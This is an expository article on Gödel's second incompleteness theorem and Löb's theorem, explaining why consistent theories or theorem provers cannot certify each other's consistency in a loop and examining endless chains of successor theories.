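# Why Two Equal Reasoning Systems Cannot Prove Each Other Sound, and What Trust Remains Possible

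## Formal proof, consistency and Löb's theorem

A formal reasoner is a system whose conclusions are the theorems that follow from a fixed set of axioms by fixed rules. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, shows that such a system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent and includes a modest amount of arithmetic. This limit also affects reasoners that rely on one another, because a guarantee that passes from one to a second and back amounts to the first guaranteeing itself.

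In the simplest case, A and B are identical theorem provers, programs that search for formal proofs and check them. B has found thousands of theorems, and A could save work by adopting them without going through the proofs. A's operators first want a proof in A that B's axioms and rules never lead to a contradiction, and B's operators want the same in return. But A and B have the same axioms and rules, so a proof in A that B is consistent is also a proof in A that A is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent prover can produce such a proof. Two different provers cannot prove each other consistent either, because no closed loop of reasonable, consistent theories can have each theory prove the consistency of the next (Łełyk and Walsh 2025, *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*).

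Builders of proof assistants, the programs that mathematicians and engineers use to check proofs, have met this limit in practice. *HOL in HOL* (2026) recounts how Harrison twice proved the kernel of the assistant HOL Light, its logical core, sound and consistent. In one proof, Harrison removed the axiom of infinity from the logic being verified. In the other, Harrison kept that axiom and gave the logic used for the verification an extra axiom that postulates a large universe. Both proofs therefore relied on a stronger logic than the one they verified. Gödel's theorem does not forbid the more modest task of checking that a program implements its logic correctly. *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) stresses this difference and cites Harrison's remark that almost all implementation bugs in the HOL family involved the renaming of variables. Those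 are faults in code, and a proof assistant can be used to look for them without proving its own axioms consistent.

### Theories and coded proofs

A theory is a set of axioms with rules of proof, where a computer can tell whether any given sentence is an axiom. *Current Research on Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (Cheng, 2020) defines a proof as a finite list of formulas, each of them an axiom or a consequence of earlier ones by a rule. A computer can therefore check any alleged proof, and by checking all finite lists in turn it will eventually print each theorem. But for any consistent theory with basic arithmetic, no computer can decide in every case whether a given sentence is a theorem. A search that has run for a year without finding a proof may still find one, or there may be none.

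The standard example is Peano Arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication. It also has one induction axiom for each formula φ: if φ holds of 0, and holds of x+1 whenever it holds of x, then φ holds of every number. PA therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a machine can check from a formula's form whether it is an axiom.

Statements in PA are about numbers, so Gödel coded proofs as numbers to let PA express statements about proofs. In a simplified version, the symbols 0, = and S get the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and a string of symbols is coded by raising successive primes to those powers and multiplying the results. The string "0=0" becomes 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can factor 90 to get the string back. A proof is a list of strings, so it gets a single code number in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's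 *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains that the choice of scheme hardly matters, as long as expressions can be converted to numbers and back mechanically.

The notation ⌜φ⌝ stands for the code of φ. A computer can check whether the number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y, and an arithmetical formula Prf(x, y) expresses this relation. For each number n, PA proves Prf(n, ⌜φ⌝) if n codes a proof of φ, and proves its negation otherwise. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is an x such that Prf(x, ⌜φ⌝)", which means that φ has a proof. When more than one theory is involved, □_A φ means that φ has a proof in A.

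Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, distinguishes three things that are easy to confuse. "A proves φ", written A ⊢ φ, is a statement about A, made from outside it, that a finite proof of φ exists. □_A φ is a sentence of arithmetic that A or any other theory can use as a line in a proof. "A proves that φ is provable", written A ⊢ □_A φ, is also a statement from outside, but about A's proving □_A φ rather than φ. If we picture A as a machine that prints its theorems, A ⊢ φ means that A will print φ. A ⊢ □_A φ means that A will print a sentence about what a search for a proof of φ would find, though it might never print φ itself.

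If A ⊢ φ, then A ⊢ □_A φ. The proof of φ has some code n, and A can verify by calculation that n codes such a proof, so A proves that such a number exists. The same reasoning covers every true sentence of the form "a number with this checkable property exists", so A proves every true claim that a proof exists, whether in A or in some other theory. Logicians call sentences of this form Σ₁, and the fact that A proves all the true ones Σ₁-completeness. The reasoning does not extend to true claims that *no* proof exists, such as the claim that a theory is consistent, because a search to confirm one would never end.

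### Consistency, soundness and reflection

A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction. Con(A) is the sentence ¬□_A ⊥, where ⊥ stands for 0=1. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is consistent, since 0=1 is false, but a consistent theory need not be sound.

For example, if PA is consistent, adding the axiom ¬Con(PA), "PA is inconsistent", gives a theory U that is consistent but unsound. U is unsound because its new axiom is false. It is consistent because if PA together with ¬Con(PA) led to a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA) by reductio, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. U even proves its own inconsistency, because any PA proof of 0=1 would also be a U proof. Yet for each particular number n, U proves that n does not code a PA proof of 0=1, which follows from a theorem that Grobner (2026) proves in *Uniformity of Consistency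 in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*. U also proves that some number does code such a proof. This does not produce a contradiction in U, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of the separate cases.

U is unreliable about provability. It proves that PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory proves everything, so U proves □_PA φ for every sentence φ. A machine that accepted every sentence U proves to be provable in PA would therefore accept every sentence. Consistency does guarantee the truth of some other claims. Suppose a consistent theory containing PA proves that some program never prints the number 7. If the program did print 7, the run up to that point would be a finite calculation, so the theory would also prove that the program prints 7 and would be inconsistent. The claim is therefore true. But consistency does not guarantee the truth of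 existence claims, such as U's claims that proofs in PA exist. A theory that proves no false Σ₁ sentence is called Σ₁-sound (many authors say 1-consistent), and U is not Σ₁-sound.

To adopt a theorem φ of B's without seeing the proof, A needs the sentence □_B φ → φ (if B proves φ, then φ), which is called reflection for φ. Reflection can be required for a single sentence, a class of sentences or all sentences. Reflection for all sentences takes a scheme with one axiom per sentence, because the single sentence "whatever B proves is true" would need a definition of arithmetical truth, which arithmetic cannot contain by Tarski's theorem. Reflection for ⊥ is Con(B). Reflection for Σ₁ sentences is equivalent to Σ₁-soundness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

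### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

People who use PA believe that what it proves is true, but in 1955 Martin Löb showed that PA can prove reflection for a sentence φ (if PA proves φ, then φ) only when it already proves φ. Löb was answering Leon Henkin's 1952 question of whether a sentence provably equivalent to its own provability is itself provable. Löb credited the general theorem to the paper's anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

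The proof needs only three facts about □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if A ⊢ φ, then A ⊢ □φ.
- D2: A ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: A ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 is the safe step described above. D2 holds because joining a proof of φ → ψ to a proof of φ and adding ψ as the last line gives a proof of ψ, and A can carry out this argument about codes. D3 requires carrying out the reasoning behind D1 inside A, which takes about a dozen pages according to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. Very weak theories can fail D3, but IΣ₁, the fragment of PA that allows induction only for Σ₁ formulas, is strong enough to satisfy it. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) reports computer-checked proofs of the three conditions, Löb's theorem and both of Gödel's theorems in the proof assistant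 Lean 4. Its proof of the second theorem covers every consistent theory that extends IΣ₁ and has mechanically recognisable axioms.

The diagonal lemma is also necessary. For any formula F(x) about a number x, there is a sentence ψ such that A ⊢ ψ ↔ F(⌜ψ⌝). A proves that ψ is equivalent to a statement about ψ's own code, but ψ does not literally contain itself.

Löb's theorem: if A ⊢ □φ → φ, then A ⊢ φ.

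The idea comes from Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists". If the sentence is true, then its condition is met, so Santa Claus exists. This argument proves the sentence itself, so the sentence is true and Santa Claus exists. Arithmetic cannot express "is true", but it can express "is provable", and that replacement turns the paradox into a proof. Suppose A ⊢ □φ → φ. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence ψ such that A ⊢ ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Every line in the table is a theorem of A.

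| Line | Theorem of A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ) | diagonal lemma |
| 2 | ψ → (□ψ → φ) | from 1 |
| 3 | □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)) | from 2 by D1 |
| 4 | □ψ → □(□ψ → φ) | from 3 by D2 |
| 5 | □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ) | from 4 by D2 |
| 6 | □ψ → □□ψ | D3 |
| 7 | □ψ → □φ | from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □φ → φ | the assumption |
| 9 | □ψ → φ | from 7 and 8 |
| 10 | ψ | from 1 and 9 |
| 11 | □ψ | from 10 by D1 |
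| 12 | φ | from 9 and 11 |

The assumption is used only at line 8. Up to line 7, the argument works for any φ and establishes only that a proof of ψ would yield a proof of φ. Line 8 lets us replace "φ has a proof" with φ, so line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1. A therefore proves ψ, and by D1 it also proves □ψ, the premise that line 9 needs to give φ. The proof does not require A to be sound, so the theorem holds for U as well as for PA.

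The converse is trivial, because if A ⊢ φ, then A ⊢ □φ → φ by propositional logic. So A proves reflection for exactly the sentences it proves, and if it proved reflection for every sentence, it would prove every sentence. If A is consistent, it therefore cannot prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true whenever an identical prover has proved it.

When φ is ⊥, the sentence □φ → φ becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, or Con(A). Löb's theorem then implies that if A ⊢ Con(A), then A ⊢ ⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The certificate the operators wanted from an identical copy would have been poor evidence anyway. An inconsistent prover proves every sentence, including the one stating its own consistency, so the certificate could not have distinguished a consistent prover from an inconsistent one.

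How consistency is formalized makes a difference. J. Barkley Rosser defined a variant of provability in which a proof of φ counts only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. A consistent theory proves that ⊥ has no proof in Rosser's sense, but this is a weak result. The theory has a proof of ¬⊥ with some definite code, so the result only requires checking that none of the finitely many smaller numbers codes a proof of ⊥.

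Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, makes a more serious challenge. Artemov accepts Gödel's theorem but argues that Con(PA) is stronger than the consistency David Hilbert had in mind when he asked for consistency proofs. Artemov replaces it with the series of sentences "n does not code a proof of 0=1", one for each n, and describes a procedure, which PA can verify, for building a PA proof of any sentence in the series. On this reading PA does prove its own consistency, and Artemov thinks this opens the way to self-verifying AI. Grobner extends the construction to set theory but warns that producing these proofs is not evidence of consistency, because if some n did code a proof of 0=1, the theory could prove every sentence, including the one saying that n does not. Both therefore ask for an argument that shows, for any given derivation, why it cannot end in 0=1. Even so, PA cannot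 get from the series to the single sentence that covers all proofs at once. If A has B's proof, it can read the last line to check that it is not 0=1. A needs the universal sentence to accept B's results without seeing the proofs, and Gödel's theorem still prevents A from proving that sentence.

### The logic GL and the ladder of theories

Löb's argument never looked inside the formula Prf. It used only the three conditions and the fixed point ψ, so one can strip the arithmetic away and study □ on its own. The result is the provability logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb. Its formulas consist of sentence letters, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies and all formulas of two forms:

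- K: □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ)
- Löb's axiom: □(□φ → φ) → □φ

Its two rules allow one to infer ψ from φ and φ → ψ, and □φ from a theorem φ (necessitation). K corresponds to D2 and necessitation to D1. D3 needs no axiom of its own because it follows from the other axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains.

Derivations that would be long in arithmetic are short in GL. The formula ¬□⊥ → (□⊥ → ⊥) is a tautology. Necessitation and K turn it into □¬□⊥ → □(□⊥ → ⊥), and Löb's axiom then gives □¬□⊥ → □⊥. In arithmetical terms, PA proves that if PA proves its own consistency, PA is inconsistent.

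Adding reflection, □φ → φ, as a further axiom makes the system inconsistent. Reflection gives □⊥ → ⊥, necessitation gives □(□⊥ → ⊥), Löb's axiom gives □⊥, and reflection then gives ⊥. The contradiction depends on applying necessitation to reflection. GLS, a system Cheng lists, has every instance of reflection but drops necessitation, and it is consistent. It suits an observer who trusts PA from outside without assuming that PA can prove that trust justified.

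In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that GL is complete for PA, meaning that a modal formula is a theorem of GL exactly when PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and reading □ as provability in PA. The theorem extends to other theories that have enough arithmetic and prove no false Σ₁ sentence. The second condition is needed because U, for example, proves its own inconsistency, which is the translation of □⊥, but GL does not prove □⊥. GL is also decidable. A program can determine whether any formula is a theorem by evaluating it on finite trees of "worlds", so GL is a practical tool for working out which theories can prove what.

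If a theory cannot prove its own consistency, one can add the statement that it is consistent as a new axiom. Let PA+1 be PA with the extra axiom Con(PA), let PA+2 be PA+1 with the extra axiom Con(PA+1), and so on. PA+1 proves in one line that PA is consistent, but it does not prove its own consistency, because Gödel's theorem applies to it too. With □ for provability in PA, the axiom added to form PA+1 is ¬□⊥. PA+1 is inconsistent exactly when PA proves □⊥, so Con(PA+1) amounts to ¬□□⊥, and each further step adds one more box.

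If PA is sound, every theory on the ladder is sound, since each new axiom is true. Starting from a theory that is merely consistent would not be enough. U is consistent but proves ¬Con(U), so adding Con(U) at the first step produces a contradiction. The ladder also has no top theory that could prove its own consistency. The union of all the PA+n still has mechanically recognisable axioms, so Gödel's theorem applies to it too, and the construction can start again from there.

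Proof assistants have ladders of the same kind. The logic of the assistant Coq contains a hierarchy of universes, which are collections of types that grow larger at each level, and *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021) notes that one can hope to prove the version with n universes consistent only in the version with n+1. Such a proof is a real theorem, but it will hardly reassure someone who doubts the lower version, since it relies on a system that assumes more. Similarly, PA+1 can prove PA consistent, but PA cannot do the same for PA+1, because Con(PA+1) implies Con(PA) and PA would then have proved its own consistency. If both provers in the opening example were upgraded from PA to PA+1, each could certify the other's old version but not the new one.

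## Testing whether a set of guarantees is circular

The upgraded provers cannot certify each other because they are copies of one theory. For several different theories, a diagram helps show which certificates are possible. It has a point for each theory and an arrow from A to B if A proves Con(B). If a route along the arrows returns to its starting point, every theory on that loop is inconsistent. The shortest loop is an arrow from a theory to itself, and for that case the test is Gödel's second theorem.

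Each point stands for a theory rather than a machine, so two machines with the same axioms and rules share one point. If two copies of PA certified each other, the drawing would show a single point with an arrow to itself. A machine that receives a new axiom needs a second point, because its new theory proves more than its old one.

A missing arrow may only mean that nobody has found the proof yet. But a designer can check a plan before anyone has proved its certificates, by drawing an arrow for each one the plan requires. If the arrows form a loop, the plan cannot work with consistent reasoners, so nobody needs to look for the proofs.

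### The proof for two theories

The proof uses three facts about what A can prove about B. The first two are familiar. A proves D2 for B, and if B ⊢ φ, then A ⊢ □_B φ. The third is a version of D3 for two theories, A ⊢ □_A φ → □_B □_A φ. If A has a proof of φ, then B can check it line by line and so prove that φ is provable in A. A can prove this implication if it can prove that B includes enough arithmetic for the checking.

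Now suppose that A ⊢ Con(B) and B ⊢ Con(A).

1. A can check B's proof of Con(A), so A ⊢ □_B Con(A).
2. The third fact, with ⊥ for φ, gives A ⊢ □_A ⊥ → □_B □_A ⊥. If A were inconsistent, B would prove that it is.
3. Con(A) is the negation of □_A ⊥. By steps 1 and 2, A proves that if A were inconsistent, B would prove a sentence and its negation. So A ⊢ □_A ⊥ → □_B ⊥.
4. The contrapositive of step 3 is A ⊢ Con(B) → Con(A).
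5. A ⊢ Con(B) by assumption, so A ⊢ Con(A).
6. By Gödel's second theorem, A is inconsistent.

B is inconsistent too. A has a proof of ⊥, and B can check it, so B ⊢ □_A ⊥. But B also proves Con(A), which is the negation of □_A ⊥.

Step 4 depends only on B's certificate. Once B has certified A, A can prove that if B is consistent, A is too. If A also certifies B, then A has proved that B is consistent, and therefore that A itself is consistent.

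The argument does not assume that A and B are sound, that they share axioms beyond basic arithmetic, or that they are equally strong. A theory can even prove the consistency of another that proves many theorems the first cannot. *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, a page on McGill University's mathematics site, gives the example of arithmetic with the extra axiom Con(ZFC), where ZFC is the standard set theory in which most of mathematics can be formalized. This theory proves ZFC consistent in one line, but neither theory is stronger than the other. The proof above shows that ZFC cannot prove this theory consistent in turn unless both are inconsistent.

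The three facts also hold in a modal logic with two boxes, one for each theory. Becker (2025), in *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics*, calls the basic system CS, after Carlson and Smoryński. It has the axioms and rules of GL for each box, plus □_A φ → □_B □_A φ and the same formula with A and B exchanged. CS is valid for any two theories of the kind Becker considers. Becker also notes that all nine two-box provability logics studied so far are decidable. A program can therefore test a proposed pair of guarantees if they can be written with two boxes.

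### Longer loops and hidden loops

In a longer loop, each theory certifies the next and the last certifies the first. Łełyk and Walsh rule this out by noting that the first theory could chain the consistency proofs together into a proof of its own consistency. This works because if A ⊢ Con(B) and B ⊢ Con(C), then A ⊢ Con(C). The proof follows steps 1 to 5, with C as the theory that B certifies. A proves that B proves Con(C). A also proves that if C were inconsistent, B would prove C inconsistent as well as consistent, and so B would be inconsistent. Since A proves Con(B), it proves Con(C).

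A loop of five theories therefore gives an arrow that skips one of them, leaving a loop of four. Repeating this step eventually gives an arrow from the first theory to itself. Any theory on the loop can serve as the first, so all five are inconsistent.

Inconsistency spreads backwards along the arrows, from a theory to any theory that proves it consistent. Suppose D is not on the loop but proves Con(A) for some A that is. A is inconsistent, and D can check the proof of ⊥ in A, so D proves both Con(A) and its negation. A theory that a member of the loop certifies may be consistent, but the certificate is no evidence of this, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement.

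In a finite drawing without loops, at least one theory has no arrow pointing to it. If every theory had one, a path traced backwards along the arrows could continue forever, and with finitely many theories it would eventually revisit one and form a loop. Every finite set of consistent theories therefore contains at least one that no theory in the set certifies, and the grounds for relying on that theory have to come from outside the set.

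Some loops are hard to see because not every link is a certificate. If B's axioms include all of C's, for example, basic arithmetic proves Con(B) → Con(C), since a contradiction in C would also be one in B. A dashed arrow from B to C can mark any implication of this form that basic arithmetic proves. A theory that certifies B then also certifies C, so a loop is fatal if even one of its links is a solid arrow.

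This is why no consistent theory can certify an extension of itself. PA cannot certify PA+1, for example, because the dashed line from PA+1 back to PA would close the loop. Arbital's *Löbstacle* describes the resulting difficulty for an AI that tries to prove a stronger successor consistent before switching to it. According to the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*, Gödel's theorem matters mainly for its bearing on what theories can prove about other theories. The book's example is Hilbert's hope of certifying a theory such as ZFC from a much weaker one.

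The implication behind each dashed line must be provable in arithmetic that all the theories share. Hamkins (2022), in *Nonlinearity and Illfoundedness in the Hierarchy of Large Cardinal Consistency Strength*, points out that ZFC proves that PA and PA+1 are consistent, so a comparison carried out in ZFC cannot distinguish their consistency strengths. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA) → Con(PA+1) because it proves Con(PA+1). A dashed line drawn from PA to PA+1 on that basis would seem to form a fatal loop with the genuine arrow from PA+1 to PA. The loop is not real, because ZFC's proof is not available in PA+1.

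### Mutual trust about one sentence

Two reasoners might ask each other for a guarantee weaker than consistency. Suppose φ is the statement that a certain program never divides by zero. A wants to accept φ if B proves it, and B wants to accept φ if A proves it. Each then has to prove reflection for φ about the other, meaning that if the other proves φ, then φ is true. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes this as one proof system trusting another, where A trusts B about φ if A ⊢ □_B φ → φ.

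If A and B trust each other about φ, both already prove φ. This is Löb's theorem for two reasoners. Every line in the table is a theorem of A.

| Line | Theorem of A | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □_B(□_A φ → φ) | A checks B's proof of □_A φ → φ |
| 2 | □_B □_A φ → □_B φ | from 1 by D2 for B |
| 3 | □_A φ → □_B □_A φ | B can check A's proofs |
| 4 | □_A φ → □_B φ | from 2 and 3 |
| 5 | □_B φ → φ | A trusts B about φ |
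| 6 | □_A φ → φ | from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | φ | Löb's theorem, from 6 |

Since A proves φ, B can check the proof and gets □_A φ. B trusts A about φ, so B proves φ as well.

When φ is ⊥, the sentence □_B ⊥ → ⊥ is Con(B), so the assumption becomes that each theory proves the other consistent. Both theories then prove ⊥, so the result for two consistency certificates is a special case. Trust about a fixed φ also passes along a chain as consistency certificates do, and if each reasoner in a loop trusts the next about φ, then each of them already proves φ.

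For the program that might divide by zero, mutual trust therefore saves no work. If A and B can both prove that they may rely on each other, each could have proved φ alone, although that proof may be much longer than the proof that the trust is justified. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) makes good use of the same circularity, because there φ says that the programs cooperate, and the aim is for φ to be provable.

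When the guarantees cover whole classes of sentences, the theorem applies to every sentence that belongs to both classes. If A and B trust each other about all equations between specific numbers, then both prove 0=1. But the derivation requires both guarantees to cover the same sentence. If A trusts B about φ and B trusts A about an unrelated ψ, line 4 is about ψ and line 5 is about φ, so line 6 does not follow. Two reasoners can therefore rely on each other about different subjects, as long as neither subject depends on the other.

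One-way trust can go much further. ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, trusts PA about every sentence of arithmetic. By the two-reasoner theorem, PA can then trust ZF only about sentences that PA already proves. So if a weaker reasoner can prove that it is safe to accept φ from a stronger reasoner that trusts it in this way, the weaker reasoner can already prove φ itself. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) studies ER, the logic of pairs in which the second theory proves every instance of reflection for the first.

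### Three worked examples

#### Two theories that each assume the other is consistent

Let A be PA with the extra axiom Con(B), and let B be PA with the extra axiom Con(A). Each definition refers to the other, which is legitimate because a version of the diagonal lemma for two sentences gives sentences α and β for which PA proves that α is equivalent to Con(PA+β) and β to Con(PA+α). A is then PA+α, and B is PA+β.

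The drawing has an arrow in each direction between the two theories, so both theories are inconsistent and both new axioms are false. The axioms would be true if both theories were consistent, and nothing seems wrong with that case, but the two arrows make it impossible.

Stiennon's technical note *Recursively-Defined Logical Theories Are Well-Defined* reaches the same result in another way. It presents a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's (MIRI) December 2013 workshop. They showed that when theories extending PA are defined by reference to what the others prove, the definitions have only one solution, in the sense that any two solutions have the same theorems.

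The proof uses Löb's theorem. Suppose PA proves that two solutions agree, meaning that they have the same theorems. All the theories contain PA, so each proves this too. Within each theory, an axiom about provability in the first solution is then equivalent to the matching axiom about the second, so the two solutions agree. We can formalize this argument in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that the solutions agree, they agree". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that they agree.

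A pair of inconsistent theories satisfies the definitions of A and B. PA proves that a theory with the axiom 0=1 is inconsistent, so adding to PA the axiom that this theory is consistent produces a contradiction, as the definitions require. Since the definitions have only one solution, A and B are inconsistent.

#### Two copies of PA+1

Two machines both use PA+1, and each proves that PA is consistent. They share a point on the drawing, with one arrow from it to PA and none back, so there is no loop. If PA is sound, both machines are sound too.

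This case differs from the first example only in which version of the other system the added axiom refers to. If each of two teams adds the axiom "the other team's system, as it stood yesterday, is consistent", the systems progress from PA to PA+1 to PA+2. If the axiom instead refers to the other system as it stands now, including its matching axiom, both systems become inconsistent.

The certificate for PA covers only results that the partner derived from the axioms of PA, so the machines need to record which results also used Con(PA). Even for results from PA alone, PA's consistency is not enough for PA+1 to trust PA about every sentence. If PA+1 trusted PA about ¬Con(PA), it could combine that trust with Con(PA) to conclude that PA does not prove ¬Con(PA). That conclusion is equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove.

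#### ZF and ZFC

ZFC contains ZF, so basic arithmetic proves Con(ZFC) → Con(ZF). The converse, Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC), is harder to prove. Gödel did so in 1938 by showing how to pick out, within any universe of sets that satisfies ZF, a smaller universe that also satisfies the axiom of choice. ZF and ZFC are therefore equiconsistent, which Hamkins defines as meaning that a base theory proves each one's consistency implies the other's.

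On the drawing, dashed lines run both ways between ZF and ZFC. The loop they form is harmless because it contains no solid arrow, meaning that neither theory has proved the other consistent. The implications show only that adding or removing the axiom of choice creates no new risk of contradiction. Gödel's result lets someone who already accepts that ZF is consistent accept that ZFC is too, but it gives someone who doubts both no reason to change their mind.

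If either ZF or ZFC proved the other consistent, it would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it would then be inconsistent. A ZF proof of Con(ZFC) would yield Con(ZF), because ZFC contains all the axioms of ZF. A ZFC proof of Con(ZF) would yield Con(ZFC), because Gödel showed that Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC). A reviewer who reads that two systems have proved each other consistent should therefore check whether the proofs establish Con(B) or only Con(A) → Con(B).

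### Endless chains without a loop

The test covers every finite set of theories, but not an endless chain, such as an unending line of systems in which each designs and certifies its successor. Suppose T₀ proves Con(T₁), T₁ proves Con(T₂), and so on forever, with no arrow returning to an earlier theory. Answering a question from Gaifman, Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently showed that such a chain can exist. All the theories in it are sound, and a single program can list them.

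An explicit chain appears in another note from the 2013 workshop, by Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, which describes joint work with Paul Christiano. Let ψ(n) be the sentence "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". The theory Tₙ is PA with one extra axiom:

ψ(n) → Con(Tₙ₊₁)

If ZFC is consistent, then for each particular n, PA can prove by calculation that n codes no such proof. Tₙ therefore proves ψ(n) and, using its extra axiom, Con(Tₙ₊₁).

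To see why the theories are consistent, first suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds no theorems to those of PA. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore equivalent to PA+1, Tₙ₋₂ to PA+2, and so on down to T₀, which is equivalent to PA+n. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

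Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZFC would then prove that T₀ is inconsistent, and from this it would prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too. The consistency of the other theories follows by induction, because if Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both Con(Tₙ₊₁) and its negation. The theories are also sound, because each consists of PA plus one true sentence.

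The chain amounts to descending through the theories PA+n, starting from the one whose number is the code of ZFC's first contradiction. If ZFC is consistent, there is no such contradiction and the descent never reaches the lowest theory, but PA cannot rule out that it does. Without the condition ψ(n), Tₙ would be PA with the axiom Con(Tₙ₊₁), and every theory in the chain would be inconsistent, because a sequence of inconsistent theories satisfies that definition and, by the uniqueness result in Stiennon's note, is the only solution.

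#### What the members cannot prove about the chain

By the second half of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's theorem, there is no listable chain of consistent theories extending PA for which PA proves the general statement "for every n, Tₙ proves Con(Tₙ₊₁)". The proof uses Löb's theorem. Let χ be the sentence "every Tₙ is inconsistent", and suppose PA does prove the general statement. Reasoning in PA, assume that PA proves χ. Every Tₙ contains PA, so every Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But every Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, so every Tₙ is inconsistent, and χ holds. PA therefore proves "if PA proves χ, then χ", and by Löb's theorem it proves χ. T₀ then proves that T₁ is both inconsistent and consistent, so T₀ is inconsistent, which contradicts the assumption that every theory in the chain is consistent.

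A loop is a special case of this. If A and B certify each other, the sequence A, B, A, B and so on is an endless chain with only two different links, and PA can verify both. In Fallenstein's chain, PA can prove each link separately but cannot prove that all of them hold. A system in that chain could certify its immediate successor, but it could not prove, using only PA, that every later system will certify its own.

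#### Stronger guarantees

Requiring each theory to guarantee more than the next one's consistency rules out endless chains. A Π₂ sentence has the form "for every x there is a y such that P(x, y)", where P is a property that a computer can check. An example is "this program halts on every input". A theory is 2-consistent if adding a true Π₂ sentence to it never produces a contradiction. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection Ranks and Ordinal Analysis*, proved that no program can list an endless chain in which the first theory is 2-consistent and each theory proves the next 2-consistent.

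The proof assumes that a chain exists and removes its first theory, T₀. The statement "from T₁ onward, each theory proves the next 2-consistent" is true by assumption, and it is a Π₂ sentence because it has the form "for every position, there is a proof". Since T₀ is 2-consistent, adding this sentence to it produces no contradiction. T₀ also proves that T₁ is 2-consistent, so the enlarged T₀ is a consistent theory that proves "such a chain exists", with T₁ as the first member. Basic arithmetic together with the assumption "such a chain exists" is therefore consistent. This argument used only basic arithmetic and that assumption, so together they prove their own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, they are inconsistent, so no such chain exists.

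The argument fails for ordinary consistency, because a merely consistent T₀ might contradict a true Π₂ sentence. It also fails for 1-consistency (Σ₁-soundness).

| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list an endless chain? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes, even one of sound theories (Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay) |
| It is 1-consistent | Yes, one of 1-consistent theories (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
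| It is 2-consistent | Not if the first theory is 2-consistent (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
| Reflection for every sentence | Yes, but the theories prove some false sentences (Albert Visser, whose proof Łełyk and Walsh reproduce) |

The theories in Visser's chain are unsound, although the chain looks like the best of the four. For every sentence, each theory proves that the sentence holds if the next theory proves it. Reflection for every sentence implies 2-consistency, so a chain of this kind cannot start from a sound theory. Visser's theories are consistent but, like PA with the axiom ¬Con(PA), not even 1-consistent.

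Antonio Montalbán and Shavrukov separately asked whether chains for 2-consistency can exist if no program has to be able to list the sequence. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how the sequence presents its theories. Suppose the sequence is computable with an oracle that can tell whether any given program halts. A chain exists if the sequence presents each theory as a set of axioms. No chain exists if it presents each theory as a program that prints the axioms, and each theory must prove that whatever program comes next in the sequence prints a 2-consistent theory. With an oracle one level more powerful, chains exist in both cases. No real computer has either oracle, so Pakhomov and Walsh's result still holds for a line of successors that ordinary programs generate.

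It is less clear whether endless chains matter outside logic. *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories* (Walsh, 2021) observes that every known example comes from self-reference or other logical tricks, and that the theories mathematicians actually use are linearly ordered by consistency strength, without endless descents. Nobody has a definition of "natural theory" that would turn this observation into a theorem. Hamkins disputes the observation and offers cautious ways of listing the axioms of ZFC as nearly natural counterexamples. An engineer designing a line of successors can deliberately choose artificial axioms, so the lack of natural examples is less of an obstacle there than in mathematics.

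### A checklist of the theorem's assumptions

The proof that theories in a loop of guarantees are inconsistent relies on four assumptions about those theories. Anyone who claims to have two consistent reasoners that certify each other should be able to say which assumption fails.

1. *Can a computer list the axioms?* If not, A may be unable to check B's proofs, because nobody can tell mechanically whether a line is one of B's axioms. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic proves that every consistent theory with listable axioms is consistent, but no program can list those axioms. A reasoner that runs as a fixed program passes this check. One that takes in new axioms from people or instruments is a different theory after each addition, and needs a new point on the drawing each time.

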